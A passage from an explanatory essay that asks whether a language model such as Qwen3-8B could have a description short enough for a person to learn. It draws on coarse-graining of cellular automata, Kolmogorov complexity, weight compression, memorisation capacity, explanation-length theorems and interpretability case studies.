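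Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for 16 rules, including Rule 30. Rule 30 can't have a prediction like the one for Rule 110, because every pattern can arise under it. It reverses the left neighbour's colour if the cell or its right neighbour is black, and copies it otherwise, so a person can find a previous row for any pattern by working from right to left. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that all 16 rules could be coarse-grained with large enough groups of cells, since simple large-scale descriptions became more common in their experiments as the groups grew. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the exhaustive search from groups of four cells to groups of seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules, and they had no way of proving that a rule has none.

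### Could a network have a coarse description?

The main reply to Wolfram's argument is that the detail of a forward pass may be irreducible, but people don't need it. To predict Qwen3-8B's next token, a person needs to know only which score is highest, and many different sets of activations lead to the same token. Following a few well-chosen quantities might therefore be enough.

Finding such a description would be much harder for a network than for an automaton. An automaton's cells lie in a row, which makes it obvious which ones to group, and they all follow the same rule, so a few hundred checks can cover every case. In Qwen3-8B, each unit in a query product takes all 4,096 inputs, and the units have no meaningful order to show which ones to group. Trying every possibility is also infeasible. Song and Grochow calculate that even a group of seven black or white cells allows about 3.4 ×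 10³⁸ ways of assigning a colour to the large cell.

A coarse description of a network would probably also be approximate. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement for every starting row. A description of Qwen3-8B that gave the right token for most ordinary prompts would not meet that standard, and an attorney could not rely on it to verify a particular score. A person could still use it to understand why the model usually gives one kind of answer rather than another.

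## Does a trained network have a much shorter description?

A coarse-grained description of Qwen3-8B would help a person only if it were short enough to learn. The published weights take up 131 billion bits. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves this to 66 billion and changes the model's scores slightly. At the human rate of about 10 bits a second, a person would still need 208 years to read the rounded weights without a break.

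The table shows how much shorter the description would have to be, depending on how much time the person has. The last column is based on one bit per letter, six letters per word (counting the space) and 100,000 words per book.

| Reading time | Bits a person can take in | Times shorter than the 8-bit weights | Equivalent in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36,000 | 1.8 million | 6,000 words |
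| One working year | 72 million | 910 | 120 books |
| A 40-year career | 2.9 billion | 23 | 4,800 books |

### The length of the shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard measure of how short a description can be. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines it for a function as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function correctly for every input. The measure also applies to strings of digits. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of 01 repeated a million times, a string of two million digits that a one-line program can print.

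The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator added. If the reader is a person, the "language" includes everything they already know, so the fixed amount may be very large. A description of Qwen3-8B for someone who speaks English could leave out English grammar.

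Most long strings have no short program, by the same counting argument that shows most matrices have no quick program. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Among strings of 66 billion bits, fewer than one in 10^9,800,000,000 has a program half its length.

A trained network, like a trained matrix, could be one of the rare exceptions. Finding out is hard because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. If someone finds a short description of the network, its complexity is at most the length of that description, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

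### The training recipe as a description

The training code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice during training) together specify a network, if the computer rounds the same way each time. The code can be very short, but the data are long. Qwen trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At one bit per letter and four letters per token, that is 144 trillion bits, about 2,200 times as long as the 8-bit weights.

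A trained network has a much shorter description if a program can generate its training data. To reproduce a network that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, you need only the rules, the training code and the random seed. Perhaps a few thousand lines then describe its millions of weights, however disorderly the weights look.

A person could not use such a recipe, though. In training, each token takes about three times as much work as in a forward pass, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust the weights. With 36 trillion tokens, training takes as much work as about 108 trillion forward passes, or more than 10¹⁸ working years by hand. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this work because it measures only the length of a program.

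### How far engineers can shrink a network

Some compression lets a computer recover every weight exactly. In the 16-bit format that Qwen used, each weight has one bit for its sign, eight for a power of two and seven for its leading digits. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so a few powers of two account for nearly all of them. A code with short symbols for the common powers needs an average of about 2.5 bits for the power instead of eight. This shortens the average weight by about a third, from 16 bits to about 10.5.

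This saving comes from better notation. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. A stenographer could copy them in shorthand, whereas Johannes Kepler found three laws that let us calculate the planets' positions. We would need something like Kepler's laws to make a network's description a million times shorter.

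Engineers shorten the description further by accepting small changes in the output. Rounding each weight to four bits limits it to 16 possible values and shrinks the model to 33 billion bits. The rounded versions often score close to the original on standard tests, but they compute a different function and sometimes produce a different token. Rounding can't go below one bit per weight, and even that would leave 8.2 billion bits, which would take 26 years to read.

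Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, that models often keep much of their overall behaviour even after losing entire layers. But a description of a pruned network has to specify which weights remain. If half remain, recording which ones takes one bit per original weight, and recording their values takes another four bits per original weight on average. To make the description readable in an hour, an engineer could keep only about 1,100 of the 8.19 billion weights, because each would need 8 bits for its value and about 24 for its position. That is fewer than the 4,096 weights in a single unit of a query product.

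In distillation, engineers train a small network to imitate a larger one. Qwen made Qwen3-8B partly this way, from larger models in the same family. The family's smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters, or 4.8 billion bits at 8 bits each. It is clearly weaker than the larger ones, and even a good imitation only partly matches the original's outputs.

Networks with narrower tasks can be far smaller. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording reported that engineers could not readily shrink networks that recognise objects in photographs below about 100,000 parameters. A person could read that many parameters, at 8 bits each, in 22 hours. They stressed that people still could not understand such small networks in any meaningful sense.

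| Version of Qwen3-8B | Bits | Times too long for one hour | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 131 billion | 3.6 million | Yes |
| Exact file compression | 86 billion | 2.4 million | Yes |
| 8 bits per weight | 66 billion | 1.8 million | Nearly |
| Half the weights, 8 bits each | 41 billion | 1.1 million | No |
| 4 bits per weight | 33 billion | 910,000 | No, but often similar scores |
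| 1 bit per weight | 8.2 billion | 228,000 | No |
| Separate model with 0.6 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 4.8 billion | 133,000 | No, and weaker |

### How much information the weights hold

If a weight holds much less information than its format allows, a shorter description of the network might exist even though nobody has found it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store. They trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. They increased the amount of data until the amount memorised stopped rising.

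The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the digits in a weight therefore store very little, which helps explain why rounding does so little harm.

The experiment also proves that some trained networks have no short description. Suppose a network has memorised 3.5 bits of random data per parameter. Anyone who has the network can then describe the data in 3.5 fewer bits per parameter. If the network also had a short description, the two descriptions together would be a short description of random data, which almost never exists. So describing the network must take at least about 3.5 bits per parameter.

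Qwen3-8B learned from text, which is full of patterns, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full, then begin to replace the memorised passages with general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model the size of Qwen3-8B could store 29 billion bits about its training data, but nobody has measured how many of those bits it needs to produce its outputs.

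Other tests give lower capacities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for small transformers that had to memorise random labels. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a model the size of Qwen3-8B would hold 6.6 billion bits, about 180,000 times as many as a person could get through in an hour.

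Facts are hard to compress because many don't follow from anything else. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as an example. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No general rule would let someone work all this out. If Qwen3-8B used 1% of its weights for such facts, at 2 bits each, they would take up 164 million bits, which would take more than two working years to read.

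A reader with an encyclopedia could skip many of these facts, but the description would still have to include the model's gaps and mistakes. Suppose the model had an even chance of answering each of a million questions correctly, with no pattern to its errors. Recording which answers were wrong would take a million bits, or 28 hours of reading. A person can learn in a minute that the model usually answers like a well-read human, but they still wouldn't know when it is wrong.

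### Must a simpler account be wrong somewhere?

Any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from the model's output on at least one input, according to Rao's complexity gap theorem. If a simpler explanation agreed with the model on every input, its shorter program would also compute the model. No such program can exist, because the model's Kolmogorov complexity is by definition the length of the shortest program that computes it.

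The theorem compares the explanation with the model's shortest program, and nobody knows how long that program is. If Qwen3-8B had a program of 36,000 bits, an exact explanation could be that short without contradicting the theorem. The theorem requires a simpler explanation to make only one error, which could be on a prompt that nobody will ever type. Rao also argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it needs to be accurate only for a limited range of inputs.

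To show that errors can be common, Rao considers functions that assign a random yes or no to every possible input of *n* bits. Listing all the answers takes 2ⁿ bits. Rao's proof shows that an explanation shorter than about 18% of the list must almost always be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the list, which is too strong, because listing 90% of the answers and saying "no" to everything else would be wrong about only 5% of the inputs. Accuracy therefore falls gradually as an explanation of a random function gets shorter, and a trained network has patterns that a random function lacks.

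Suzuki and Wang relate the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the model's task. They measure performance by surprise. If a model gives the right output a probability of 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits, and if it is certain of the right output, the surprise is zero. Apart from small terms, they prove that

surprise + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the right output, given the input.

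A faithful explanation lets someone calculate the model's probabilities, and a code based on those probabilities can specify the right output in about as many bits as the surprise. Together, the explanation and the code describe the output, so they can't be shorter than its shortest description. Suzuki and Wang conclude that if the task is complex and the model performs well, a completely faithful explanation must be too long for people to interpret.

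The inequality never requires more than about 1,720 bits of explanation for a single 100-token answer, apart from a fixed constant, and a person could read that much in three minutes. This is because an output's complexity is never much greater than its length, and 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary take about 1,720 bits to write down.

It becomes much stronger if we treat many questions as a single input. Suppose a model correctly answers a million yes/no questions whose answers follow no pattern. The answers take a million bits to describe, so if the model is certain of them all, any faithful description of the model must be about that long. This is the balloon argument in mathematical form. It probably rules out a one-hour description of everything a language model does, but not one that would take a career to read.

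Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex a real task is. A short program that produced good text would show that the task is simple. They think such a program is unlikely, because nobody managed to generate text well before large language models. Their proof covers only completely faithful explanations. They recommend explaining just the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for a particular use.

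### Two arguments from programs and rules

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, asks when a program has an algorithm in the ordinary sense, meaning a description people can pass on that is much shorter than the program. A network's full list of weights doesn't qualify. Seiller proves that as programs get longer, the share that have such an algorithm approaches zero. If "much shorter" means the square root of the program's length, the algorithm for a 66-billion-bit program could have at most 256,000 bits, which would take about seven hours to read.

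The proof applies to typical settings of the weights, just as the counting argument applies to typical strings. A trained network is far from typical, because almost no setting of 8.19 billion weights produces grammatical English, and training finds one that does. Seiller says only that we should not expect generic weights to have a short algorithm, and leaves open whether trained weights do.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses the history of expert systems to argue that no set of rules can fully explain a language model. Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, were programs that applied if-then rules engineers had collected by interviewing specialists. Cheng reasons that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules covering every input, and that such a set would be equivalent to an expert system, which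 is weaker than a language model.

The claim about expert systems is the weak step. The rules people managed to write were less capable than a language model, but that doesn't mean every possible set of rules is. The instructions for a forward pass are themselves readable rules, and with 8.19 billion weights written in, they match Qwen3-8B exactly. The failure of expert systems is better evidence that rules with the same abilities would have to be very long, or that interviewing experts is a poor way to find them.

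Cheng also argues that rules can't capture skills in which every variable depends on the others. In an ancient Chinese story, the butcher Cook Ding must adjust the angle of his wrist to the gap between the bones, the depth of the blade and the force of the previous cut, and each of these depends on the rest. But such dependence doesn't always make a description long. All the planets pull on one another, for example, and Newton's law of gravitation describes the pull in one line.

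### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the terabytes of weights in an advanced model to an explanation that a person can keep in mind, which would take up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If this were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be much simpler and more efficient.

A shorter description wouldn't necessarily make a model more efficient, since a short program can take a very long time to run. Limiting the description to a paragraph would also be very strict. At 10 bits a second, a person reads a kilobyte in 13 minutes, and people spend years learning medicine or law. But even a description that took a working year to learn would be 910 times shorter than the 8-bit weights, and no method that engineers use comes close to that reduction.

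Their argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. They think much of a model's complexity deals with situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. A short account that kept only the main patterns would fail in those cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Lillicrap and Kording similarly argue that any small set of rules for playing Go well leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. If a language model is like this, each extra page of description would correct a few more errors, but the description would still be far from complete.

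### A network that adds by turning a circle

People have found short descriptions of some trained networks. In the best-known case, which Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding*, researchers trained a small network on modular addition and then worked out its method. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, that number is 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

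Nobody had told the network how to add. It had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines two angles *x* and *y* with identities such as

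cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then scores each possible answer by how close that answer's angle, *z*, is to the total, using the formula cos(*x* + *y* − *z*). For 9 + 5 on the clock, the answer 2 scores cos 0° = 1, the answer 3 scores about 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network adds up scores from several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly.

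This procedure fits on one page, while the network has many thousands of weights. It explains which answer gets the highest score, but it doesn't reproduce every score exactly. An even shorter description, "add the numbers and take the remainder", predicts every answer as long as the network makes no mistakes. But it leaves out the circles, so it doesn't explain how the network finds those answers.

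The network had a short description because its task had one. Park points out that the researchers could decode it only because they recognised the mathematics, and that the largest models are many orders of magnitude bigger. The example shows that trained networks are not always too disorderly to describe. But it is weak evidence that language models have short descriptions, because nobody knows a short set of rules for language.

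### Taking a language model's weights apart

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues tried to find simple parts inside a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each table of weights as a sum of simpler tables, which they call subcomponents. Each entry in a subcomponent is the product of one number from a list for the rows and one from a list for the columns, as in a multiplication table. A subcomponent with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns therefore takes 2,000 numbers to specify instead of a million.

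A computer adjusted the subcomponents so that they added up to the original weights and so that as few as possible mattered for any one token. About 10,000 ended up in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered for each token. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another responds to the word "it". Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single subcomponent.

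The full set of subcomponents is probably not much shorter than the original weights. Judging by its parameter count, the model is probably 768 numbers wide, so its layers would contain about 28 million weights. The 10,000 subcomponents would take between 15 and 38 million numbers to write down. The description is much shorter only for a single token, where a person could ignore about 98% of the subcomponents.

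Even that description is approximate. With all the subcomponents in use, the model predicted text almost as well as the original, reaching the level the original had about 82% of the way through its training. With only the subcomponents that seemed to matter for each token, it reached about the level the original had after 12%. Bushnaq and colleagues then had a program search for the most damaging ways to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The removals it found after 20 rounds changed the model's predictions moderately, but those it found after 320 rounds left them almost unrelated to the original's. So subcomponents that seem unimportant can matter a great deal in certain combinations.

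Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that a short description of the weights a model uses isn't the same as a short description of its calculation. A list of 205 subcomponents shows which weights matter, but not what happens when their results pass together through softmax or the functions inside the feed-forward block, where the effect of one can depend on all the others. Two equally short lists could correspond to calculations of very different complexity. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's calculation is, and they describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

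Two of the leading interpretability teams no longer make a complete account of a network their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team long tried to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. This proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate and catch misbehaviour in current models, so the change shows that the work is hard and slow, but not that a short, complete description doesn't exist.
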